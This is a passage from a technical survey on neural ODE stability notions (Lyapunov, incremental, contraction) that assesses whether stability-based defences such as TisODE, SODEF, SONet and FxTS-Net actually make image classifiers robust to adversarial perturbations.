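A contraction bound limits the distance between any two trajectories, which is what a robustness certificate requires. Many neural ODE designs instead have a proof that an *equilibrium*, a state $x^*$ with zero velocity, is stable. This proof compares each trajectory with $x^*$, but by itself gives little information about how two neighbouring trajectories move relative to each other.

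### Stability of an equilibrium

An equilibrium $x^*$ is *Lyapunov stable* if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that every trajectory starting within $\delta$ of $x^*$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of it at all later times. The trajectories need not get any closer to $x^*$. For example, the origin is Lyapunov stable under rotation about it, with $\delta = \varepsilon$.

*Asymptotic stability* adds convergence to $x^*$. Control theorists write both requirements as one inequality,

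$$\|x(t) - x^*\| \le \beta(\|x(0) - x^*\|,\, t),$$

where $\beta(s,t)$ is zero at $s = 0$, increases with $s$, and falls to zero as $t$ grows. The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points whose trajectories converge to $x^*$. The stability is global if the basin is the whole space. In *exponential stability*, $\beta(s,t) = Ce^{-\lambda t}s$ for some $C \ge 1$ and $\lambda > 0$.

*Input-to-state stability* concerns an equation $\dot x = f(x,u)$ with an outside input $u(t)$. Put the equilibrium for $u = 0$ at the origin. The requirement is

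$$\|x(t)\| \le \beta(\|x(0)\|, t) + \gamma\Big(\sup_{s \le t}\|u(s)\|\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is zero at zero and increasing. The input may be a disturbance, or an image that the vector field receives throughout the run. An uncertain parameter, such as the mass of a vehicle, counts as a constant input.

### Stability between trajectories

*Incremental stability* replaces the equilibrium with a second trajectory. Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller (2013), in *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability*, adapt a definition that David Angeli published in 2002:

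$$\|x(t) - y(t)\| \le \beta(\|x(0) - y(0)\|,\, t).$$

*Incremental input-to-state stability* allows the two trajectories to have different inputs $u$ and $v$, and adds $\gamma(\sup\|u - v\|)$ to the bound on the distance between them. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) restricts this definition to a forward-invariant set and allows any metric for the distance. It also defines a weaker "practical" version that adds a constant to the bound. The bound then never falls below that constant, however small the perturbation, so it can certify a classifier only at inputs with a large enough margin.

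Contraction gives $\beta(s,t) = e^{-\lambda t}s$ in a fixed norm or metric, and $Ce^{-\lambda t}s$ after conversion to Euclidean distance. Definitions of contraction differ on whether they include $C$. *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate, 2022) allows any positive $C$, while *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) sets $C = 1$ in the Euclidean norm. The definition alone makes the flow map's Lipschitz constant less than 1 at every $T > 0$ only when $C = 1$. The 2025 paper's matrix condition, $J + J^\top \prec -\rho I$ for the Jacobian $J$, guarantees a contraction rate of $\rho/2$, although the paper gives it as $\rho$.

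Contraction also covers inputs, provided that changing the input changes the velocity by at most $\ell$ times as much. We can split the relative velocity of two trajectories into two parts:

$$\dot x - \dot y = \big[f(x,u) - f(y,u)\big] + \big[f(y,u) - f(y,v)\big].$$

The first bracket shrinks the distance at rate $\lambda$, by the contraction theorem. The second adds at most $\ell\|u - v\|$ per unit of time. Integrating gives

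$$\|x(T) - y(T)\| \le e^{-\lambda T}\|x(0) - y(0)\| + \frac{\ell}{\lambda}\big(1 - e^{-\lambda T}\big)\sup\|u - v\|.$$

A constant change in input can have a lasting effect on a contracting system, even though the effect of an initial perturbation fades. For example, the equation $\dot x = -x + u$ contracts at rate 1, but raising $u$ by 0.1 moves its equilibrium by 0.1.

The table below gives each property's bound on the distance between two final states. $d$ is the distance between the two starting points, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their distances from the equilibrium, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the largest sizes of the two inputs.

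| Property | What may change | Bound at time $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | initial state, within $\delta$ of $x^*$ | $2\varepsilon$ |
| Asymptotic stability | initial state, where the bound holds | $\beta(r_1,T) + \beta(r_2,T)$ |
| Exponential stability | initial state, where the bound holds | $Ce^{-\lambda T}(r_1 + r_2)$ |
| Input-to-state stability | initial state, inputs, parameters | $\beta(r_1,T) + \beta(r_2,T) + \gamma(m_1) + \gamma(m_2)$ |
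| Incremental stability | initial state | $\beta(d,T)$ |
| Incremental input-to-state stability | initial state, inputs, parameters | $\beta(d,T) + \gamma(\sup\|u-v\|)$ |
| Contraction | initial state; inputs and parameters with the term above | $Ce^{-\lambda T}d$ |

The bounds for an equilibrium come from the triangle inequality and do not depend on the distance $d$ between the two starting points, so they give no Lipschitz constant. The incremental bounds do go to zero with the perturbation, but proving that some $\beta$ exists does not give a numerical bound at a finite $T$. A certified radius needs an explicit $\beta$, which contraction provides.

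### Which property implies which

Exponential stability implies asymptotic stability, which implies Lyapunov stability. Input-to-state stability implies global asymptotic stability when the input is zero. Contraction implies incremental stability, and the input bound above extends this to incremental input-to-state stability.

Incremental properties also imply the matching properties of an equilibrium because, as *A differential Lyapunov framework for contraction analysis* (2012) notes, one of the two trajectories can be the equilibrium itself. Contraction can also guarantee that an equilibrium exists. *Enforcing contraction via data* (2024) includes the theorem that a time-invariant system contracting on the whole space, in a weighted Euclidean norm, has exactly one equilibrium, and that every trajectory converges to it exponentially.

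For linear equations the implication also runs the other way, according to *Backstepping design for incremental stability* (2010), since the difference between two solutions solves the same equation. Nonlinear equations can break it badly. Consider this simplified version of an example by Rüffer and colleagues:

$$\dot x = -x + \|x\|^2\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}x.$$

In polar coordinates, the system is $\dot r = -r$, $\dot\varphi = r^2$. Every trajectory spirals into the origin, and its distance from the origin at time $t$ is $e^{-t}$ times its initial distance. The origin is therefore globally exponentially stable with $C = 1$. If we add an input $u$ to the right-hand side, the system is also input-to-state stable, with $\|x(t)\| \le e^{-t}\|x(0)\| + \sup\|u\|$.

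Outer trajectories turn faster than inner ones. If two trajectories start on the same ray, at distances 10 and 10.49 from the origin, the outer one has turned half a revolution further by $t = 1/2$. They are then on opposite sides of the origin and 12.4 apart, about 25 times their initial separation of 0.49. Starting further out can make this factor arbitrarily large, so no single $\beta$ can bound the distance between trajectories. The Euclidean logarithmic norm of the Jacobian at $x$ is $\|x\|^2 - 1$, so the system is contracting on any disc around the origin of radius less than 1, but at distance 10 neighbouring trajectories can separate at rate 99.

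*A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example of a discrete-time system that is exponentially input-to-state stable, yet nearby points can move far apart. Each step shrinks the state and rotates it, anticlockwise in the right half-plane and clockwise in the left, so two points just either side of the lower vertical axis move up opposite sides of the plane. With a shrink factor of 0.99 and a rotation of 0.1 radians per step, two such points that start at distance 1 from the origin, however close together, are 1.7 apart after 15 steps. This map jumps at the axis. The flow map of a neural ODE with a Lipschitz vector field cannot jump, and Grönwall's inequality at least limits how far apart nearby trajectories can move in a given time.

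Incremental stability can also hold where no bounded solution exists. In the equation $\dot x = t - x$, also from Rüffer and colleagues, the distance between any two solutions shrinks like $e^{-t}$ while both grow without bound. They call a system *convergent* if all its solutions approach one bounded solution. By this definition, $\dot x = t - x$ is not convergent, while the spiral is, despite not being incrementally stable. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (2016) gives counterexamples showing that neither property implies the other in discrete time either.

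Rüffer and colleagues prove that convergence and incremental stability coincide on a compact forward-invariant set, but their proof also shows why the result is of little use for certification. They derive incremental stability from convergence by taking the smaller of two bounds. One is Grönwall's bound, which is proportional to the initial distance, and the other starts from the diameter of the whole set and decays with time. Grönwall's bound is smaller for a small perturbation and a short run, so the theorem supplies a $\beta$ without improving the certified radius.

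### Overshoot in a linear system

The linear equation that illustrated overshoot earlier, whose matrix $A$ has $-1$ on the diagonal and a single off-diagonal entry of 10, has every property in the table. Its flow map is

$$e^{At} = e^{-t}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10t \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so a displacement in the second coordinate feeds the first before it fades. The largest growth factor is 3.7 at $t = 1$ and does not return to 1 until about $t = 3.6$. The weighted-norm certificate, $20e^{-0.75t}$, falls below 1 only after $t = 4.0$. A classifier that stops at $T = 1$ stops close to the worst possible moment.

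### Two stable equilibria

The equation $\dot x = x - x^3$ has exponentially stable equilibria at $-1$ and 1 and an unstable equilibrium at 0. Trajectories that start at $-0.01$ and 0.01 are 1.66 apart by $t = 5$, and the distance between them approaches 2. The derivative of the velocity with respect to $x$ is $1 - 3x^2$, which has a maximum of 1 at $x = 0$, so the Lipschitz constant of the time-$T$ flow map is exactly $e^T$.

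The equation is also a gradient flow, with velocity equal to minus the slope of the energy $E(x) = (x^2 - 1)^2/4$, so the energy decreases along every trajectory that does not start at an equilibrium. Since $E(x) = E(-x)$, the two trajectories have the same energy at every moment while the distance between them grows a hundredfold. A strictly decreasing Lyapunov function therefore does not by itself limit how far apart trajectories move.

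Published wording can blur this distinction. Huang and colleagues write that the inequality $\dot V \le 0$ "establishes a contraction condition", and call the system strictly contracting when $\dot V < 0$. Here "contraction" refers to the value of $V$. That is enough for their certificates, which are about invariant sets, but the inequality does not provide the Lipschitz bound that a reader would expect from the term's meaning in contraction theory.

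### Negative eigenvalues at every state

If all eigenvalues of the Jacobian at an equilibrium have negative real parts, the equilibrium is locally exponentially stable. But even if the eigenvalues have negative real parts at every state, the distances between trajectories do not necessarily all shrink.

Take a rotation matrix $S$ and a diagonal matrix $D$ of activation slopes:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad DS = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

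Both eigenvalues of $DS$ are zero, but its symmetric part has an eigenvalue of $+0.5$, so Euclidean distances can grow at that rate. They can still grow when every slope is positive and a little damping is added. With slopes 1 and 0.1, the eigenvalues of $D(S - 0.1I)$ have real part $-0.055$, but its Euclidean logarithmic norm is about $+0.40$.

The slopes change along a trajectory, and the growth can then accumulate. Suppose the slopes are $(1, 0.1)$ while a displacement turns from the vertical axis to the horizontal one, and $(0.1, 1)$ while it turns back. The displacement grows by a factor of 5.5 over the 11 time units that the two quarter turns take, even though the eigenvalues have real part $-0.055$ throughout. Decay at that rate would shrink it to 55% of its original size. If the pattern repeats, the displacement grows without limit. Each Jacobian is stable and so contracts in some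 weighted norm, but no single weighted norm works for both.

*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* studies a network of the form $\dot x = \sigma((A - \gamma I)x)$ with $A$ antisymmetric. Its stability proof shows that the Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts, and the paper infers from this that the length of the state never increases. The inference fails for $A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and a leaky ReLU with slope 1 for positive arguments and 0.1 for negative ones. The velocity at $(1,1)$ is then $(0.9, -0.11)$, so the length of the state is increasing there. Even if the inequality held, it would not prove the theorem, which concerns the distance between two states. In a nonlinear network, a bound on the length of each state does not bound their difference in proportion to the perturbation.

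### From a stable equilibrium to a robust classifier

The informal argument for stable neural ODEs is that a stable equilibrium makes perturbations fade, which in turn makes the classifier robust. Both inferences rely on facts that the stability proof does not establish.

1. **Basin.** The original and the perturbed initial state must lie in the same basin. Local stability guarantees a basin of some size, which may be smaller than the perturbation.
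2. **Transient growth.** Convergence to a common equilibrium allows the trajectories to move apart first.
3. **Finite time.** The classifier reads the state at $T$. A perturbation that fades eventually may be near its peak then.
4. **Encoder and output layer.** A perturbation of the image reaches the flow multiplied by up to $\|A_1\|$, and what remains at $T$ has to be smaller than the output layer's margin allows.
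5. **Input in the vector field.** If the image also enters the vector field, perturbing it moves the equilibrium itself.

In the abstract of *Stable Neural Flows*, Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2020) describe asymptotic stability as "leading to robustness against input perturbations". Their model is a gradient flow $\dot x = -\nabla_x\,\varepsilon(u, x)$, where a neural network computes the energy $\varepsilon$ from the state $x$ and the input $u$. The equation $\dot x = x - x^3$ has this form. Their stability proposition is local, and shows that an isolated set of minima attracts nearby trajectories if the energy curves upwards in every direction at those minima. They also say that almost every trajectory reaches some stable set, but this would not guarantee that neighbouring inputs lie in the same basin.

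Even the weaker claim does not follow from Massaroli and colleagues' assumption that the energy is smooth and bounded below. The energy $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ satisfies this assumption but has no minimum, and its gradient flow drifts towards $-\infty$ forever. In their classification experiments the last step of the energy is a sigmoid, so minima at infinity are a real possibility. They also write that nothing guarantees a steady state by the end of the run, and they add a penalty on the final speed to the training loss.

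One of their experiments also shows what happens when the energy depends on the input. The model learns $y = -u$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1, which an ordinary one-dimensional neural ODE cannot represent because its trajectories cannot cross. The simple energy $(x + u)^2/2$ solves the task. Starting from $x(0) = u$, the state is $x(t) = -u + 2ue^{-t}$. The flow contracts at rate 1 for each fixed $u$, but changing $u$ by 0.1 changes the limit by 0.1. Any model that fits this function, whether or not it is stable, must change its output by as much as its input changes.

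Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate objected in 2022 that the robustness claim is "not supported by theoretical analysis or numerical validation". The objection is fair, because the experiments fit a function and classify two-dimensional point sets, and none measures accuracy under attack or added test noise. In 2025 Zakwan and colleagues added that asymptotic stability "might not be appropriate" for robustness because, as Rüffer and colleagues showed, the distance between trajectories can become arbitrarily large after a finite time.

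The cited example supports this less directly than it seems. It requires starting points arbitrarily far from the limit solution, but bounded pixel values give a bounded set of initial states. On a compact invariant set with a single limit, Rüffer and colleagues' theorem excludes arbitrarily large separation. A plain gradient flow also cannot spiral. Its Jacobian is minus the matrix of second derivatives of the energy, which is symmetric, so Euclidean distances can grow only where the energy is not convex. The spiral belongs to a generalised flow that Massaroli and colleagues propose, $\dot x = A(x)\nabla\varepsilon$ with $A + A^\top$ negative definite. For the plain version, a better counterexample is $\dot x = x - x^3$, where trajectories separate because the energy has a second minimum, and the separation occurs entirely between $-1$ and $1$.

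### What a known basin does prove

When the basin is known, Lyapunov stability can certify a classifier without a bound on the distances between trajectories. Suppose $\dot V \le -2\lambda V$ holds wherever $V \le c$. Every trajectory that starts in this sublevel set then satisfies $V(x(T)) \le e^{-2\lambda T}c$. If the output layer assigns class $y$ to all states in the smaller set defined by this bound, every initial state with $V \le c$ receives class $y$. If the image enters only through the encoder and its initial state lies inside the larger set at distance $\rho$ from the boundary, the certified radius is at least $\rho/\|A_1\|$.

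For the spiral, $V = \|x\|^2$ shows that all trajectories starting within 10 of the origin are within 0.07 of it at $T = 5$, however far apart they were at $t = 1/2$. If the output layer assigns a single class to the disc of radius 0.07, perturbing a starting point within the larger disc cannot change its class.

For $\dot x = x - x^3$, take a classifier that outputs the sign of $x(T)$, and let $V = (x-1)^2$. Then

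$$\dot V = -2x(x+1)\,V,$$

which is negative for every positive $x$ except 1. Every interval $|x - 1| \le r$ with $r < 1$ is therefore forward invariant. An initial state of 0.5 keeps its class under any perturbation smaller than 0.5, for every $T$, and no larger radius is possible. The Lipschitz certificate divides the final state by $e^T$. It gives a radius of 0.31 at $T = 1$ and 0.007 at $T = 5$, because it charges every pair of trajectories for the separation that occurs only near 0.

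The basin boundary is easy to find in one dimension, where it is a point, but in a trained network with hundreds of dimensions it is a surface of unknown shape. A chosen $V$ usually certifies only part of the basin, because the inequality can fail at a state whose trajectory still converges to $x^*$. The largest sublevel set on which the inequality holds therefore gives a lower bound on the basin's size.

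## Lyapunov-stable equilibria as a defence against adversarial inputs

Nobody knows the basins of attraction of a trained image classifier, so several groups have trained networks to have stable equilibria near the data and measured the benefit by attacking the networks. Most of their evidence comes from *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, then moves the image back within the allowed distance of the original.

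### TisODE: slowing down at the end of the run

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, compared neural ODE classifiers with convolutional networks of about the same size. They trained both on MNIST images with and without added noise. Under PGD attacks that shifted each pixel by up to 0.2, the neural ODE was 64.7% accurate and the convolutional network 32.9%. With shifts of up to 0.3, accuracy fell to 13.0% and 0% respectively.

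Their explanation is that trajectories of a differential equation cannot cross. In one dimension, a trajectory that starts between two others stays between them, which limits how far a perturbed output can move. But the two neighbours may move far apart, as they do near 0 in the earlier example $\dot x = x - x^3$. In two or more dimensions, a trajectory can go around its neighbours, so the argument gives no bound.

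To strengthen the effect, Yan and colleagues proposed TisODE, the "time-invariant steady neural ODE". The vector field no longer depends on time, and the training loss includes the penalty

$$\left\|\int_T^{2T} |f(z(t))|\,dt\right\|,$$

where the bars inside the integral take the absolute value of each coordinate. Suppose a perturbation moves the initial state from $z(0)$ to $z(T')$, a later point on the same trajectory. The output then moves from $z(T)$ to $z(T + T')$, and the penalty bounds the distance between them. This covers only perturbations along a single curve, while an attacker can push the features in any direction.

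Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) objected in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* that the penalty is exactly zero if $f = 0$ everywhere, even though the flow map is then the identity and every perturbation reaches the output layer at full size. The equation $\dot x = x - x^3$ is a worse case. By $T = 10$, trajectories from $-0.01$ and $0.01$ are within about 0.00001 of $-1$ and 1, so the penalty is almost zero although the gap has grown a hundredfold.

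The gains over a plain neural ODE were modest. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD at 0.3 rose from 13.0% to 13.2%. The largest gain, from 19.9% to 26.5%, was under the one-step Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) at 0.5.

### SODEF: features near stable equilibria

Kang and colleagues' own design, SODEF, aims to place the features of each image close to a stable equilibrium. It has three parts:

1. A feature extractor, which is an ordinary image network, turns the image into a vector $z(0)$.
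2. A neural ODE, whose vector field is a two-layer network, carries $z(0)$ to $z(T)$, with $T = 5$ in most experiments.
3. A fixed output layer computes the logit of class $l$ as $v_l \cdot z(T)$, where $v_l$ is a unit vector that training never changes.

The class vectors point as far away from one another as possible. Let $a$ be the largest cosine between any two of $k$ unit vectors. Then

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = k + \sum_{i \ne j} v_i \cdot v_j \le k + k(k-1)a,$$

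so $a$ is at least $1/(1-k)$. Vectors from the centre of a regular simplex to its corners reach this value. For three classes they form angles of 120 degrees. The advantage over perpendicular vectors shrinks as classes are added, since the best angle is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 for a hundred.

Training also constrains the vector field. With $J$ for the Jacobian of $f$ at $z(0)$ and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data, the constraints are

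$$\mathbb{E}\|f(z(0))\| < \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,J_{ii} < 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[|J_{ii}| - \sum_{j \ne i}|J_{ij}|\Big] > 0,$$

where the conditions on $J$ apply to every row $i$. A near-zero velocity means that the feature is almost an equilibrium. The negative diagonal and its dominance over the rest of the row are there to make that equilibrium stable.

For a single matrix, they do. Let $\lambda$ be an eigenvalue of $J$ with eigenvector $u$, and choose the row $i$ for which $|u_i|$ is largest. That row of $Ju = \lambda u$ is

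$$(\lambda - J_{ii})\,u_i = \sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij}u_j.$$

Dividing by $u_i$ leaves ratios $u_j/u_i$ of size at most 1, hence

$$|\lambda - J_{ii}| \le \sum_{j \ne i}|J_{ij}| < |J_{ii}|.$$

So $\lambda$ lies in a disc centred on the negative number $J_{ii}$, and the disc is too small to reach the imaginary axis. Every eigenvalue therefore has a negative real part. Kang and colleagues use this result, the Levy–Desplanques theorem, because penalising matrix entries takes less computation than finding eigenvalues during training.

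The row condition is stronger than Kang and colleagues need. A negative diagonal with strict dominance means that $J_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i}|J_{ij}| < 0$ in every row, which is equivalent to $\mu_\infty(J) < 0$. If a network satisfied this with some margin throughout a convex, forward-invariant region, the contraction theorem would give its flow map an infinity-norm Lipschitz constant below 1 on that region, but Kang and colleagues require the condition only at the starting features and on average.

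### Why SODEF certifies nothing

A constraint on the average can hold despite many violations. For example, if $J_{ii}$ is $-3$ at half of the features and $+1$ at the other half, its average is $-1$. Kang and colleagues minimise a still looser loss, which sums the entries over all neurons before penalising them, so one strongly damped neuron can offset several undamped ones.

The features also cannot all be stable equilibria. If $f$ is zero throughout an open set, its Jacobian is zero there too, and no eigenvalue is negative. Kang and colleagues prove this and therefore require only a small velocity. To show that the constraints are achievable, they take $f(z) = -\beta(z - z_l)$ around one point $z_l$ per class, with $\beta$ small enough to keep the average speed below $\varepsilon$. This flow contracts at rate $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.001$ and $T = 5$, it shrinks a perturbation by half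 a percent. A network can therefore meet all the SODEF constraints and still be very close to the identity map, which is what they criticise in TisODE.

Even near a true stable equilibrium, the theory gives no usable bound on how large a perturbation the model can withstand. Kang and colleagues rely on the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which a flow near such a point behaves like its linearisation after a continuous change of coordinates. The theorem guarantees that this holds in some neighbourhood but does not give the neighbourhood's size, and they acknowledge that an exact perturbation bound is hard to obtain. There is also no bound on how much the feature extractor magnifies a change to the image.

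### SODEF under attack

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, SODEF kept 55.59% accuracy under PGD, compared with 3.21% for a plain neural ODE and 3.80% for TisODE. On MNIST, the accuracies were 45.25%, 1.56% and 1.82%, respectively. The CIFAR-10 attack took 20 steps of size 0.1 within a radius of 0.1, so the search was coarse because each step was as long as the radius.

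Kang and colleagues also tested SODEF on images perturbed to fool an ordinary ResNet-18. Such a transfer attack is made without using the target network, so it should do less damage than a direct attack. However, it reduced accuracy to 34%, compared with 55.59% under the direct attack. They suggest that the differential equation may be hiding useful gradients from the direct attack, which is called *gradient masking*.

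A smaller experiment separates the effect of the flow from that of the output layer. It uses the linear flow $\dot z = -CC^\top z$, which contracts in the Euclidean norm whenever $C$ is invertible. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 29.2% with the fixed class vectors but only 5.6% with an ordinary trainable output layer. A network with the fixed vectors and no differential equation reached 20.5%. Contraction in the middle of a network does little if the output layer can magnify the remaining differences. Direct attacks were stronger than transferred ones, so there was no sign of gradient masking.

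SODEF's most impressive results are against AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Another, Square, searches by trial and error without gradients. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100 for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5.

| Integration time $T$ | APGD, cross-entropy loss | Square | AutoAttack |
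|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.05 | 87.05 | 4.87 |
| 6 | 23.67 | 87.20 | 4.33 |
| 7 | 69.67 | 86.90 | 30.66 |
| 8 | 85.33 | 86.33 | 78.80 |
| 10 | 86.88 | 86.75 | 79.10 |

Without perturbations, accuracy is about 88% at every $T$. Kang and colleagues attribute the rise to stability, which has longer to remove a perturbation as $T$ grows. But exponential decay is gradual, and it is hard to see why it should have almost no effect up to $T = 6$ and almost its full effect by $T = 8$. Accuracy under Square barely changes, so only the attacks that depend on gradients become less effective. On CIFAR-10 at $T = 10$, Square did more damage than APGD, leaving 85.55% accuracy against 92.67%. A strongly contracting flow shrinks gradients along with perturbations, and the gradients may become too small to compute accurately while adversarial images still exist.

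Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, independently retested a version of SODEF whose feature extractor came from a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training (training on attacked images). Kang and colleagues had reported that SODEF raised this network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76% for pixel shifts of up to 8/255. Part of their test ran SODEF on images that AutoAttack had generated against the TRADES network. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find a perturbation that causes an error. It often fails against a robust network, so most of these images were unperturbed.

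Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD on every image, kept increasing the loss even after a misclassification, and then tested SODEF on the resulting images. On 1,000 test images, SODEF's accuracy was 52.2%, while the TRADES network alone had 53.9% under AutoAttack. For Euclidean perturbations of length 0.5, the figures were 58.2% and 59.1%. These gaps of 17 and 9 images are too small to show that SODEF lowers accuracy, but the reported improvement no longer appears. The comparison also favours SODEF, which was tested only on transferred images, while AutoAttack targeted the TRADES network directly.

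### SONet and adaptive solvers

*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* introduced SONet, a neural ODE with antisymmetric weights, and showed why its good results were misleading. One version replaces only the first layer of a ten-layer residual network with a stabilised block. Trained without adversarial examples, it classified 91.57% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 62.35% under 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 0.031. The same residual network trained with TRADES scored 76.29% and 45.24%.

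Replacing all the layers gave no further benefit. Accuracy fell from 61.62% under the 20-step attack to 24.25% after 1,000 steps, compared with 55.43% for the version with one stabilised layer. If stability were protecting the network, more stable layers should have made it more robust.

The numerical solver mattered far more. The following CIFAR-10 results, in percent, are for a larger residual network with a stabilised first layer. DOPRI5 is an adaptive Runge–Kutta solver, and its tolerance sets how much error it accepts per step.

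| Solver | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed step 1 | 94.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, fixed step 1 | 92.06 | 0 | 0 |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22 | 71.20 | 63.20 |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32 | 63.87 | 46.20 |

A plain neural ODE showed the same pattern, with 42.69% under 20-step PGD for DOPRI5 at tolerance 0.1 and 0% for both fixed-step solvers.

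An adaptive solver can mislead a gradient attack because the times at which it evaluates the vector field depend on the image. For each proposed step, DOPRI5 computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order estimate of the new state and treats their difference as the error. If the error is too large, it rejects the step and tries a shorter one. Otherwise it uses the error to set the length of the next step. During an attack on a plain neural ODE at tolerance 0.1, the solver divided the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.262 after one attack step, at 0.253 after 100 and at 0.244 after 1,000.

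With a coarse tolerance, moving the division point changes the computed output even where the exact solution would hardly change. A gradient that treats the division as fixed misses this effect, and the output can jump when the solver rejects or adds a step. PGD then follows a direction that no longer increases the loss. Tighter tolerances should weaken the effect because accurate computations all approach the same solution, and the table shows the expected fall in robust accuracy.

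Masking by the step size is probably only part of the explanation. With one Euler step of length 1, the block is a residual layer. For an antisymmetric matrix $A$, the linear version of that step gives $\|(I + A)v\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + \|Av\|^2$, so it stretches vectors whose length the exact flow would preserve. The networks at 0% had therefore lost the stability of the differential equation as well as the adaptive steps.

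Other attacks test whether the robustness was real. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack increases a margin between logits instead of the usual cross-entropy loss. SPSA estimates a useful direction from the effect of random changes to the image, so it needs no gradients. Under the same limit of 0.031, the network that had scored 62.35% fell to 0% under CW and 11.68% under SPSA. With all layers stabilised, accuracy was 11.20% under CW and 15.10% under SPSA. The TRADES network scored 39.77% under CW and 65.97% under SPSA.

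CW computes gradients through the same adaptive solver, yet it found damaging perturbations within the allowed limit for essentially every image. Some of PGD's failure must therefore come from its loss function, perhaps because cross-entropy has a very small gradient when a network is confident. Masking by adaptive steps cannot explain Yan and colleagues' results, because they used Euler's method with a fixed step of 0.1. However, they tested only with FGSM and PGD.

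SONet's stability theorem would not have guaranteed robustness in any case. It states that two sufficiently close inputs produce close outputs for every running time. The eigenvalue argument in its proof, as explained earlier, does not establish this. Moreover, the theorem assumes positive damping, and the experiments set the damping to zero. The smallest undamped example, with one neuron in each half of the state, is

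$$\dot x = -\tanh z, \qquad \dot z = \tanh x.$$

The quantity $\ln\cosh x + \ln\cosh z$ is constant along every trajectory, so trajectories are closed loops. Larger loops take longer, with the loop through $(2, 0)$ taking 10.97 time units and the one through $(2.1, 0)$ taking 11.34. Two trajectories that start at those points, 0.1 apart, are half a turn out of step and roughly 4 apart after about 168 time units. A smaller initial gap only delays the separation, so no single radius for the initial gap keeps trajectories close for all running times.

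### Reaching the equilibrium in a fixed time

Exponential stability brings the state closer and closer to an equilibrium, but a classifier stops at a set time. Luo, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *FxTS-Net*, train for *fixed-time stability*, which requires every trajectory to reach the equilibrium by a common deadline. Their condition on a Lyapunov function $V$ is

$$\dot V \le -\alpha_1V^{1 + 1/\mu} - \alpha_2V^{1 - 1/\mu}, \qquad \mu > 1.$$

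The $\alpha_1$ term dominates when $V$ is large and the $\alpha_2$ term when it is small. To find the deadline, substitute $w = V^{1/\mu}$, which gives $\dot w \le -(\alpha_1w^2 + \alpha_2)/\mu$. However large $w$ is at the start, it reaches zero within

$$\mu\int_0^\infty \frac{dw}{\alpha_1w^2 + \alpha_2} = \frac{\mu\pi}{2\sqrt{\alpha_1\alpha_2}}.$$

The values that worked best on CIFAR-10, $\mu = 2$, $\alpha_1 = 10$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, give a deadline of 0.993, just before the classifier stops at $T = 1$.

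During training, $V$ is half the squared distance to a target state $h^*$. The algorithm finds $h^*$ by starting at the network's final state and taking three gradient steps that reduce the classification loss for the correct label. The training loss then penalises violations of the inequality along trajectories, including some with perturbed features. The same target can't be computed for a new image because the correct label is unknown.

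Luo and colleagues' main theorem assumes that this loss reaches zero, which no continuous vector field can achieve for $\mu = 2$. The inequality requires a speed of at least $\alpha_2/\sqrt 2$, here 0.71, until the state reaches $h^*$. The state must then stay there, so its speed has to drop to zero instantly. A trained network can at best approximate the condition, and Luo and colleagues give no robustness bound for an approximate solution.

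Perturbations enter this model differently than in SODEF. All hidden states start at zero and the image acts as a constant input to the vector field, so a perturbation alters the velocity throughout the run. In the robustness theorem, the perturbation adds a constant, proportional to its size, to the right-hand side of the inequality for $\dot V$, so the state ends up near $h^*$ instead of at it. The size of that neighbourhood depends on Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor, vector field and Lyapunov function. Luo and colleagues do not compute these constants, so the theorem yields no certified radius.

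The attack results are weak evidence too. On CIFAR-10 with shifts of up to 8/255, FxTS-Net had an error rate of 36.03% under PGD and 39.48% under APGD, compared with 37.58% and 40.93% for an undefended ResNet-18. At 16/255, the undefended network had an error rate of 38.27% under PGD but 60.45% under the single-step FGSM. An iterative attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step one, so these PGD runs were far from the worst case.

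### Matching basins to decision regions

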